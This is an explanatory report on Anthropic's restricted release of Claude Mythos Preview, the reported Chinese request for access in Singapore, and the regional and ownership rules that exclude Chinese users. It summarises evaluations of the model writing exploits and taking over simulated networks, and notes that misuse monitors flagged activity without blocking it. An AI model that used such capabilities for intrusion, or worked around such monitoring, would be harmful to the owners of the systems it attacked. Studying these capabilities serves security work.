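# Anthropic's refusal to give China access to Claude Mythos, April 2026

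## What was Claude Mythos Preview, and who could use it in April 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, because it was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic gave it to about fifty organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. At a private meeting in Singapore that month, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic to let China use the model, and the company refused.

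Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, develops the Claude family of AI models. In spring 2026 it was fighting the US Defense Department in court. *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after talks over the military's use of Claude broke down.

### Vulnerabilities and exploits

Large programs always contain mistakes, many of which do little harm. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can use, for instance to crash a machine, copy private data or take the machine over. A vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about is called a zero-day. The makers fix a vulnerability by issuing a patch, a corrected version of the code, and anyone who has not installed the patch stays exposed. An attacker who knows of a vulnerability still needs an exploit, which is working code that uses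 the flaw to break into or disrupt a system.

Like attackers, defenders search code for vulnerabilities. They often write exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and helps them decide what to repair first. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own testing team (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. Those improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities, so Anthropic had no purely defensive version to offer.

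### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this one would be hard to exploit. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

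Carlini and colleagues put the cost of a thousand runs of the model over OpenBSD at under $20,000. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the documents it was withholding, so that readers could later confirm it had those documents at the time. It also hired security contractors to review the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports.

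In a late-May update to the announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent deserved the serious rating. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had been patched. The company attributed the low number of patches to the normal 90-day disclosure window, some undercounting, and maintainers who already had more reports than they could handle.

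In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a fantastic PR move, thought something was "fishy" about the data, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, describes the controlled experiments. On Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran in each of ten attempts. This mostly means that the puzzles had become too easy. CyberGym is harder because a model has to reproduce a known vulnerability in a real open-source project from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 over 1,507 tasks, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

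The claim that Mythos Preview succeeds 72.4 per cent of the time at writing exploits almost certainly comes from a test on the Firefox browser. Anthropic took 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages. It gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each, 250 in all, to turn a crash into an exploit that could run arbitrary code. Carlini and colleagues counted 181 working exploits, which is 72.4 per cent of 250. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

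That is a huge jump, but the conditions were easier than those of a real attack. Anthropic had removed the browser's process sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, along with other layers of defence. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed the flaws in the next version. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, though when Anthropic repeated the test without them, the model still did better than its predecessors. The 72.4 per cent therefore measures how often Mythos Preview could turn a known crash into an exploit in a weakened copy of an old version of Firefox. It does not measure the odds of the model breaking into a given bank or ministry.

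The best independent evidence from April comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

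The AI Security Institute's practice networks had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once somebody had given it network access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In April the model failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. The institute later tested a newer version, which completed that simulation in three of ten attempts and the original network attack in six of ten. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the network attack, in three of ten attempts.

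In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI came closest to answering Schneier's objection. It gathered all the public evidence it could find and considered finding vulnerabilities separately from writing exploits. It judged that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits. It also combined about fifteen tests into one index and placed the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

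Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had put a lot of money into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the model's real advantages in discovery were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

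Schneier may well be at least partly right about discovery. The strongest evidence of Mythos Preview's abilities concerns exploits, which attackers need and defenders use mainly to check and rank flaws.

### Why Anthropic held it back

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's skill at developing exploits was a primary motivation for Anthropic's restricted rollout. They were most concerned that it could join partial exploits into a complete attack.

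No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model, and the company itself chose who would be an exception. Anthropic's system card states in a footnote that the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of commitments on assessing the dangers of its models, did not require it to withhold this one. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from the model to be low in the areas the policy covers, such as biological weapons.

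Anthropic argued that a limited release would let the people who maintain the most important software start on repairs before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because developers would use them to remove bugs before releasing software. But they warned that attackers could benefit more in the short term if AI companies released such models carelessly.

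Anthropic could have released the model with filters to block dangerous requests, and planned to do something similar eventually. But a request to find a flaw looks much the same whoever makes it. As late as 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like this.

Less than three weeks later, Anthropic released a successor in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, with added safeguards to block high-risk work in fields such as cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 went to approved users (Anthropic, 2026). Both went offline three days after the release on the US government's orders, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Washington lifted its export controls on them on 30 June.

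### How Project Glasswing worked

Approved organisations got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began on the day of the announcement. Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not publish their names. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the initial total at roughly 50.

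Under the terms, partners could use the model only for cybersecurity work on their own code and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

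The safeguards depended heavily on choosing the right partners. Automatic monitors looked for signs of misuse, such as someone building a computer worm, but according to Anthropic's system card they did not block anything, so that trusted defenders could work freely. Vetted organisations therefore had more or less the model's full hacking ability. Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group in a private online forum had also gained access, without vetting, on the day of the announcement.

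The named partners were all American. Anthropic did not disclose where the other 40 or so were based, so outsiders cannot list every country that had access in April. Most of what is known about particular countries comes from officials and companies who said they were still waiting for access.

### Who else was outside

Some US government agencies were waiting for access. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services, did not have the model. The National Security Agency was using it, although its parent department, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, was reportedly trying it out, and the Treasury was negotiating for access.

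Anthropic planned to give roughly 70 more companies and organisations access, which would have brought the total to about 120. Late on 29 April an administration official told Lowenkron and Anderson that the White House opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, cited a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing down the government's own work with the model. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gave a second reason, the risk of misuse. Anthropic denied the shortage, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still talking to the government about giving others access.

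None of the reports describes a formal ban, but the White House's objection shows that Anthropic had little freedom to choose who could use the model. The White House objected to companies Anthropic had picked, so it would hardly have accepted a user in China.

Most of America's allies also lacked access. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model in mid-April. Only Germany's agency had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, said the EU had little leverage because Anthropic would face binding obligations only if it put the model on the European market. Britain was the exception, thanks to its AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and a record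 of testing models before their release.

Pressure from Brussels did not bring quick access. In May Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice. A Commission spokesman responded that the EU would secure access if needed once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be let into Glasswing. The agency began testing about three months later, using Mythos 5. It still did not have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

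Japan was also still waiting for access on 13 May, when Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026) cited a Nikkei report that the country's three largest banks would be the first Japanese companies to get the model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had probably told the banks this in person the day before, which suggests that the US government was involved in foreign access by then. Some American banks already had the model, while European and British banks were still hoping for it, according to Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026).

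Anthropic expanded access more widely on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries after what it described as weeks of close collaboration with the US government, existing partners and others. The Japanese government was among them, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). Anthropic did not publish the list of countries, but the Financial Times named fourteen of them, which Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeated. They include France, Germany, India, South Korea, Australia and Canada, but not China.

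## What did the Chinese side ask for in Singapore, and did it speak for Beijing?

The New York Times broke the story on 12 May 2026 in *China Sought Access to Anthropic's Newest A.I. The Answer Was No*, by Volz, Barnes, Frenkel and colleagues. According to the article, a member of a Chinese think tank made the request, and US officials believed the Chinese government had a part in it, though the headline attributes the request to China itself.

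### The meeting

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foreign-policy institute, hosted the closed-door meeting in Singapore in April, according to telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a short summary of the Times article. The Chinese representative pushed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and the company refused. Officials at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, were alarmed when they heard about the exchange. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April, so the request probably came within about three weeks of that date.

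telecomlive attributes the belief that Beijing approved the request to US officials. For the conversation itself it cites only the Times, and does not say whether the paper heard about it from people in the room or from officials who learned of it later. A participant could report what the Chinese representative said. An official in Washington would be passing on a version that somebody else had already interpreted. The alarm at the National Security Council is the sort of thing that only people in or close to the government could have described.

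The Times also reported that the Chinese Embassy in the United States said it was not familiar with the request and denied that the request had anything to do with the Chinese government. The embassy did not deny that someone had made the request.

The representative's name and institute, the exact wording of the request, and the kind of access sought are not public. Not knowing the kind of access is the most serious gap, because "access to Mythos" could mean very different things.

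On the same terms as Project Glasswing's partners, a Chinese bank would have got a monitored tool for checking its own systems, though the tool could also write exploits. A Chinese laboratory might instead have wanted to measure how dangerous the model was, as the UK's AI Security Institute had done. A copy of the model's parameters would have been a far bigger request, since Anthropic could not have monitored its use or taken it back.

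One later report suggests that the Chinese side wanted access for ordinary use. In August, The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that officials in Beijing questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for "normal purposes". But that was almost four months after the request in Singapore, and the officials may have wanted something different from what the think tank representative had asked for.

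### How a Track 2 dialogue works

The Singapore meeting was a Track 2 dialogue, in which experts from two countries discuss a problem their governments care about. The experts do not formally represent their governments and cannot commit their countries to anything. They are typically academics, think tank researchers and retired officials or officers, and meetings on AI may include staff from the companies that build the models. Participants can usually repeat what they heard, as long as they do not reveal who said it. Official diplomacy is Track 1, and diplomats often use the term Track 1.5 when serving officials join the experts and speak in a private capacity.

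Governments tolerate and sometimes encourage these meetings because asking unofficially carries little risk. A minister whose formal proposal is rejected suffers a defeat and reveals what the government wants and perhaps lacks. If a professor raises the same idea informally, the ministry can learn how the other side would react and still deny having asked. The other side can also refuse or show interest without taking an official position.

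The listener, however, has to guess how much authority is behind the question. The professor may be passing on a ministry's idea, testing a personal one that a ministry has heard about and not objected to, or just arguing. Experts have some reason to leave this vague, because people listen more closely to someone who seems to have government contacts.

It can be unclear whether people in unofficial talks speak for their government, as it was at the start of the secret talks that led to the Oslo Accords of 1993. In January of that year, two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began meeting officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Norway. Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, backed the academics, but the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, did not know about the first meeting. Israel sent a senior diplomat only in May, once the talks looked promising.

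### What the two sides usually discuss

Unofficial meetings mattered more than usual for AI because, by April 2026, the two governments had held only one formal dialogue on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024. Scott Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts at Carnegie, wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls.

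Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes the aftermath. Its writer had taken part in several Track 2 exchanges and wrote it shortly before the Times story appeared. Some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation had not seriously engaged with the risks of advanced AI. A few months later the US organised a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. The Trump administration then showed little interest in reviving the dialogue, and most of its negotiations with China on AI concerned chips and computing power. Think tanks, experts and companies from the two countries kept meeting throughout.

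According to Geopolitechs, the two sides at these meetings often mean different things by "AI safety". The Chinese participants mostly raise current, practical matters, such as American chip restrictions, model registration with regulators, content rules, and copyright in training data. Many of them think China already has a fairly complete system of AI regulation, and ask why a country without even a basic federal AI law should lead the conversation. The Americans answer that state laws and existing consumer-protection rules already cover a good deal. They would rather talk about models that deceive people or escape human control, and about systems for early warning and cross-border incident reporting.

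According to the Geopolitechs account, some Chinese observers think the US proposes mutual limits when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is large. They also think that once the US has a strategic technology, it tries to stop others from getting it. Mythos Preview would have seemed to fit this pattern, since every partner Anthropic had named was American. A Chinese expert who held this view could have raised the model with Anthropic's staff in Singapore without being told to.

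Even so, the request went well beyond what the American side had offered. According to Geopolitechs, the American experts suggested working together on testing, standards and principles for reducing risk. They mentioned biosecurity assessments, controls on what AI agents may do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They argued that none of this required the countries to share their core models or sensitive technical details.

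Singer set similar limits. He wanted the two countries to compare how they organise red teams, but not to explain how they prompt models into disclosing sensitive data or to share specialised knowledge, in fields such as biology, that could increase the risks. He also rejected easing US chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Even Singer, who wanted talks and thought 2026 a much better time for them than 2024, held this position, so the Chinese representative can hardly have expected easy agreement.

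Singer also wanted the US government to work closely with AI developers on any official dialogue, because developers know their products best and can help keep the talks from giving away secrets. The same expertise makes them useful at unofficial meetings. But because developers attend those meetings, a Chinese participant could make the request directly to Anthropic, without going through the US government.

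### How Chinese think tanks relate to the state

The representative came from a Chinese think tank, but that shows little about who was behind the request, because these institutes vary a lot in how close they are to the government. Some are part of it. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, whose scholars write for foreign readers, is a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Others belong to universities, and some are, at least on paper, private companies or non-governmental organisations.

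The Grandview Institution, a private think tank in Beijing, regularly takes part on the Chinese side in Track 2 meetings. Before founding it, Ren Libo spent ten years at the state news agency Xinhua, half of them editing classified reports for the party leadership. Grandview says in Chinese that it takes on major research commissions from central decision-making bodies and ministries, including the Foreign Ministry. British officials have called it an interlocutor for the Chinese government, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that it had links to Chinese intelligence.

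People at an institute like Grandview can also connect foreigners with the state. In October 2025, Grandview hosted an American delegation that included the former senator Sam Nunn, for talks on preventing the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It took the visitors to the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's International Department. Those talks, along with meetings in other countries, contributed to a joint statement that appeared at the 2026 Munich Security Conference. In December 2025, Grandview's people met a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former deputy secretary of state.

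If the person in Singapore came from an institute like that, the US officials' reading would be easy to believe. But the Center for China and Globalization, also in Beijing, is harder to classify. It is legally a non-governmental organisation, but critics dispute its independence, partly because of its founders' reported ties to the Communist Party. Yet Chinese censors have removed some of its reports, so a well-connected researcher can evidently still say things the authorities dislike.

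Neither institute has any known connection with the Singapore meeting, but they show how much depends on a name missing from the public record.

Two features of the Chinese system make it hard to separate private initiative from official business. First, researchers at state institutes and universities generally need permission to travel abroad for work, so somebody in authority will often know which meeting they are attending and roughly what it is about. This amounts to weak approval, since it does not cover every question a researcher might ask there. Second, some institutes send information back, as Grandview can by submitting assessments to the senior leadership through a system of classified internal reports. A researcher who hears something interesting from an American AI company therefore has good reason to write it up, even if nobody asked for it.

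### Did Beijing send the request?

US officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to telecomlive. The Times reports that they considered it all but certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed it. The difference is important because approval could mean that a ministry knew what the representative planned to raise and let it go ahead, whereas direction means that somebody in the government wanted the question put to Anthropic and chose a person to do it.

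It is quite plausible, from what is publicly known about Chinese institutes, that Beijing approved the request. The claim that Beijing directed it needs more evidence and depends mostly on what the officials knew, but telecomlive reports their conclusion without their reasons. If they had intelligence about this particular conversation, such as an intercepted message or a source in Beijing, their confidence should count for a lot. They might instead have reasoned that Chinese think tanks do not make requests like this without permission. Any China specialist could make that inference, and it is less certain because some institutes are more independent-minded.

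The embassy's denial also does little to settle whether Beijing was behind the request. The embassy would have denied involvement whether Beijing had nothing to do with the request or had used a think tank so that it could deny involvement. The diplomats in Washington may also not have known what another part of their government had arranged in Singapore.

The scope of the request is somewhat better evidence that a government was behind it. A curious researcher might have asked for a few weeks of testing at one laboratory. According to the Times, the representative wanted Anthropic to change its position and let China have access, which sounds more like a state's request. But this argument depends heavily on the exact wording, which nobody has published. "You should let us test it" and "you should open it to China" are easy to confuse in a second-hand account, and they would suggest that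 different people were behind the request.

The request also fits what Chinese officials have wanted at other times. Their delegation in Geneva had pressed for access to American chips, and by August officials in Beijing were themselves complaining about Mythos. This makes it more plausible that the government would have welcomed access in April. It is weaker evidence that the government sent someone to ask, because Chinese experts share many of these grievances and, as Geopolitechs shows, voice them freely at Track 2 meetings.

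Requests for Mythos were also common that month. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported on 17 April that One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs, three large Indian financial technology companies, had pushed Anthropic to let them test the model on their own systems. One person Bloomberg quoted described an "urgent call" with Anthropic. Germany's cybersecurity agency was already talking to Anthropic, and American agencies were also trying to get the model. Worry about a powerful hacking tool is enough to explain why people wanted to try it, even without government direction. But the Indian companies were asking on behalf of their own businesses. A think tank has no payment network to protect, so its representative must have been speaking for somebody else's interests, or for a general view of what China deserved.

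The choice of channel is harder to interpret. Going to Anthropic directly made some sense, because the company had chosen its first partners itself and the two governments had no regular dialogue on AI. A formal request to Washington would have created a record of China asking an adversary for help, and probably of the adversary refusing. But an official channel was opening up. Geopolitechs notes that on 24 April a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi. A government preparing for those talks might have wanted to find out beforehand how Anthropic would respond, or it might equally have preferred to wait and avoid an awkward story just before the summit.

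People at Track 2 meetings do propose things that their governments have not endorsed. Geopolitechs describes American experts suggesting that both countries eventually hard-code a "killing switch" into their most advanced systems so that humans could always shut them down. The White House had little enthusiasm for AI safety talks for most of that period, so it probably did not suggest the idea. Chinese participants have less room to improvise, because they risk more by displeasing the authorities. But they clearly argue and complain at these meetings, and a demand for access to Mythos could have come out of such an argument. Telecomlive's word for the approach, "cornered", also suggests that somebody forced the conversation on the Anthropic staff, although that person could have been acting on instructions.

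On the public evidence, somebody in the Chinese system probably knew about the meeting and would have welcomed the request, and it is reasonable to suspect that somebody approved the request in advance. The stronger claim that the government directed it rests on the word of US officials, who may well be right, but outsiders have no way to check.

The representative could also have acted alone and then reported Anthropic's answer to Beijing. The government would have learned the company's position without asking. To Washington, that would have looked almost the same as a request that Beijing had ordered.

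## Which rules already kept Chinese users away from Claude?

Whoever was behind the request in Singapore, it came from China, where Anthropic sold none of its models and which it calls an unsupported region. China had never been on the list of places where people may use Claude, and since September 2025 the company had also turned away Chinese-owned businesses elsewhere. Anthropic set these rules itself, and American law mostly did not require them in April 2026.

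### The list of supported countries

People may use Claude only in countries on a list that Anthropic publishes. The company opened its chatbot to the public in July 2023, in the United States and Britain. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* reported the first big expansion, to 95 countries, later that year. The expansion left out China, but it also left out Canada, so a country's absence did not necessarily mean that Anthropic saw it as an adversary. Anthropic added Canada in 2024 but still has not added China.

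The list takes effect through contracts. Anthropic's (2024) terms for businesses using Claude through Google's cloud already limited them to supported countries. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service* both require customers to follow the Supported Regions Policy, which contains the list. Anthropic may ask a business to prove its identity and may suspend its account if it breaks the policy. Breaking the policy is a breach of contract but not in itself a crime.

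The Chinese government had its own restrictions. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules and, in many cases, register with the authorities. The state's internet filters also block the main American chatbots. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that some people in China used them anyway through VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country. Anthropic therefore could not have opened Claude to the Chinese public just by adding China to its list. Selling a tool to one bank or laboratory would probably have been easier, since the Chinese rules mainly concern services for the public.

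### The ownership rule of September 2025

A Chinese company can get around a rule based on location by setting up a subsidiary in a supported country and opening an account from there. The Financial Times pointed to a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

Anthropic tried to close the gap on 4 September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which extended its ban to organisations controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. That includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The Decoder reported that the rule took effect immediately and also covered customers who used Claude through another company's cloud.

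Anthropic first argued that companies controlled by an authoritarian state can face legal demands to share data or help the intelligence services, and would find these hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff might prefer. It named no statute, but China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Looking at who owns a customer makes sense given this concern, because a parent company that receives an order from Beijing can pass it on to its subsidiary in Singapore. But the rule is blunt. It treats a Chinese-owned video game maker the same as a Chinese-owned defence contractor, even if neither has done anything wrong.

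Anthropic was also worried that these customers could use Claude to build applications that ended up serving the Chinese military and intelligence services, or use distillation to compete with American and allied companies. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one so that it picks up the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic is an American company, so its concern about competition is commercial as well as strategic.

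Anthropic's commercial terms already forbid all customers, including American ones, from using Claude to train a competing model. But Anthropic can enforce that clause only after it catches a customer breaking it, while an ownership rule lets it refuse the customer from the start. In the months after the update, Anthropic publicly accused particular Chinese users of hacking and of distillation.

### Working through the ownership test

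A software firm in Singapore that is 60 per cent owned by a Beijing company may not use Claude, even though Singapore is a supported country, because the stake is above 50 per cent. The same presumably applies if three Chinese companies own 20 per cent each, since Anthropic wrote of ownership by "companies" in the plural.

If the Beijing company owns 45 per cent, the Singapore firm passes the ownership test but could still be ineligible. Anthropic's ban applies to any ownership structure that gives an unsupported region control, and a majority stake is only one example. A shareholder with 45 per cent can control a company if the other shares are scattered among small investors, or if its shares carry extra votes. If a Singaporean family holds the other 55 per cent and runs the business, the firm should be eligible. Anthropic did not define control in the announcement, so it has a lot of discretion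 over the cases in between.

Ownership is harder to judge when it runs through a chain of companies. If the Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in Malaysia, multiplying the stakes (0.6 × 0.6) gives the Beijing company 36 per cent of the Malaysian firm, below the threshold. Looking at each link separately gives a different result. The Beijing company has a majority of the holding company, which has a majority of the Malaysian firm, so the Malaysian firm counts as majority-owned by the Beijing company. The US Treasury uses this second method for its sanctions.

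Anthropic's announcement covers ownership held "directly or indirectly" but gives no method for calculating it, so the 50 per cent test alone does not settle this case. The wording on control very probably does, because the Beijing company can normally choose the holding company's directors, who can choose the Malaysian firm's. That is control from an unsupported region, even with an economic share of 36 per cent.

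The Chinese think tank fell under the ban by location alone, whether a ministry ran it or it was a private company like the Grandview Institution. It made no difference that its representative was in Singapore, a supported country, during the conversation. Anthropic's rules exclude organisations registered in an unsupported region, along with their employees abroad, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), which examined the wording in force from May.

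The Indian companies that asked for Mythos Preview the same month were in a supported country, so they only had to persuade Anthropic to let them into Project Glasswing. A Chinese applicant had to do that and also get an exception to the regional rules.

Anthropic could have made an exception. Its commercial terms allow amendments that both parties sign, and the company can change the terms for everyone with 30 days' notice. The reported demand that Anthropic change its position suggests that the Chinese side knew about the rules and was asking the company to set them aside.

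### What the rule cost, and how China reacted

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would cost the company the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, a figure that Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) and others repeated. The executive also expected to lose some business to competitors. The Financial Times thought the rule might affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

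The figure is a rough estimate from an interested party, and the reports do not give the period it covers. That August, Anthropic had said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. If the executive meant annual revenue, a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 per cent of that. This is more than a token amount, though Anthropic could afford it, having just raised $13 billion from investors.

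Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had spent 15 years at international firms in China, told the AFP news agency that this was the first time a major US AI company had imposed "a formal, public prohibition of this kind". Cook thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because American providers already faced barriers in China and the affected companies had been choosing Chinese AI. This is consistent with the executive's estimate if most of the lost revenue came from subsidiaries abroad. Cook also expected people to ask whether other AI companies would or should do the same.

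When reporters asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, about the rule, he replied that he did not know about it, but that Beijing was against turning trade and technology into political tools or weapons. *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, drew on the same AFP story that RTÉ carried. It mentioned national security risks but left out Anthropic's warning about military and intelligence services. It also mentioned that Anthropic had recently agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of pirating their books.

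Beijing's public response was fairly mild. It had little reason to complain loudly about losing a chatbot it barred its own citizens from using, and Chinese companies had decent models of their own. Mythos Preview was different because no Chinese company was known to have anything like it in April 2026.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI limited sales to China a year before Anthropic's update, so Semafor's description of the update as the first time a US AI company had done so is too broad. China was missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries too, but developers there had been able to reach its models through the API, which lets a company's software send requests to a model. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). GZERO Media's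 *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted that OpenAI gave no specific reason.

Cook's narrower claim is better supported. OpenAI blocked traffic by location, whereas Anthropic publicly excluded companies based on who owned them, citing national security. OpenAI's 2024 measure would not have blocked a ByteDance office in Singapore from the API on the basis of its location. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also said in 2024 that its service for customers in China would not change.

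In 2026 OpenAI still publishes a list of supported countries and treats everywhere else as unsupported. People who use its services from an unsupported country, or offer them there, risk losing their accounts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Since 20 November 2026 the company has also screened outside platforms that connect users directly to its models, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported beforehand. These platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. OpenAI therefore addresses indirect access by checking these platforms, while Anthropic checks who owns the customer.

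Google has left mainland China off its lists of supported locations for the Gemini chatbot and API. It is not known to have had an ownership threshold like Anthropic's, in 2025 or since. Location rules at all three companies would therefore have applied to a Chinese think tank, though Anthropic's policy was the strictest towards Chinese businesses abroad.

### What US law required in April 2026

No general American law prohibited a company from letting customers in China use an AI model over the internet, and no law required Anthropic to serve them. The relevant rules were mostly export controls, which forbid the transfer of technology to foreign countries or persons or require a license for it. These rules were poorly suited to online access.

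The Commerce Department's export rules cover goods, software and technical information. A customer who sends questions to a model on an American server receives answers but not the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009 onwards, the department said that letting someone use a computer or program online is generally not an export of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the department control remote access as well. Its supporters evidently thought that existing law did not fully cover such access.

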